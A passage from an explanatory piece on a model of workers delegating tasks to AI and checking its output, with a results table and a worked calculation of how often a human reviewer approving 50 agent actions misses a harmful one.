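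In Huang and colleagues' example, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. The table shows the results of their formulas for a worker who needs 2.5 units of effort to do the task by hand.

| Worker | Best choice for the worker | Success | Value to worker | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | do it by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Poor at checking | delegate, never check | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
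| Good at checking | delegate and check | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The worker who is poor at checking skips it because it would find too few errors to be worth the effort, not out of laziness or overconfidence. Delegating benefits the worker more than the extra failures hurt them, and the employer bears most of the loss.

The model also predicts that a small difference in checking skill can abruptly change how a worker behaves. If the cost of doing the task by hand is only 1.3 units, a worker with a checking skill of 0.22 on Huang and colleagues' scale does everything by hand and succeeds 75 per cent of the time. A worker with a skill of 0.24 delegates everything, checks lightly and succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. Training that slightly improves people's checking could therefore make the results worse, although training that improves it a lot would make them better.

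These numbers are assumptions chosen to illustrate the theory. The model also leaves out reviewers rejecting correct work, which wastes time and may introduce new errors. Because the model is a set of equations about a task rather than a series of states, a model checker could not combine it with a model of the AI system.

That combination would matter for AI agents that take many actions in a row. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions, each with a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, and a reviewer must approve every one. If the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 5 per cent. If the reviewer catches only half, it is 22 per cent. Both figures assume that the reviewer is equally careful with all 50 actions. A more realistic model would let attention fall as the number of approvals grows, and someone would have to measure how fast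 it falls.
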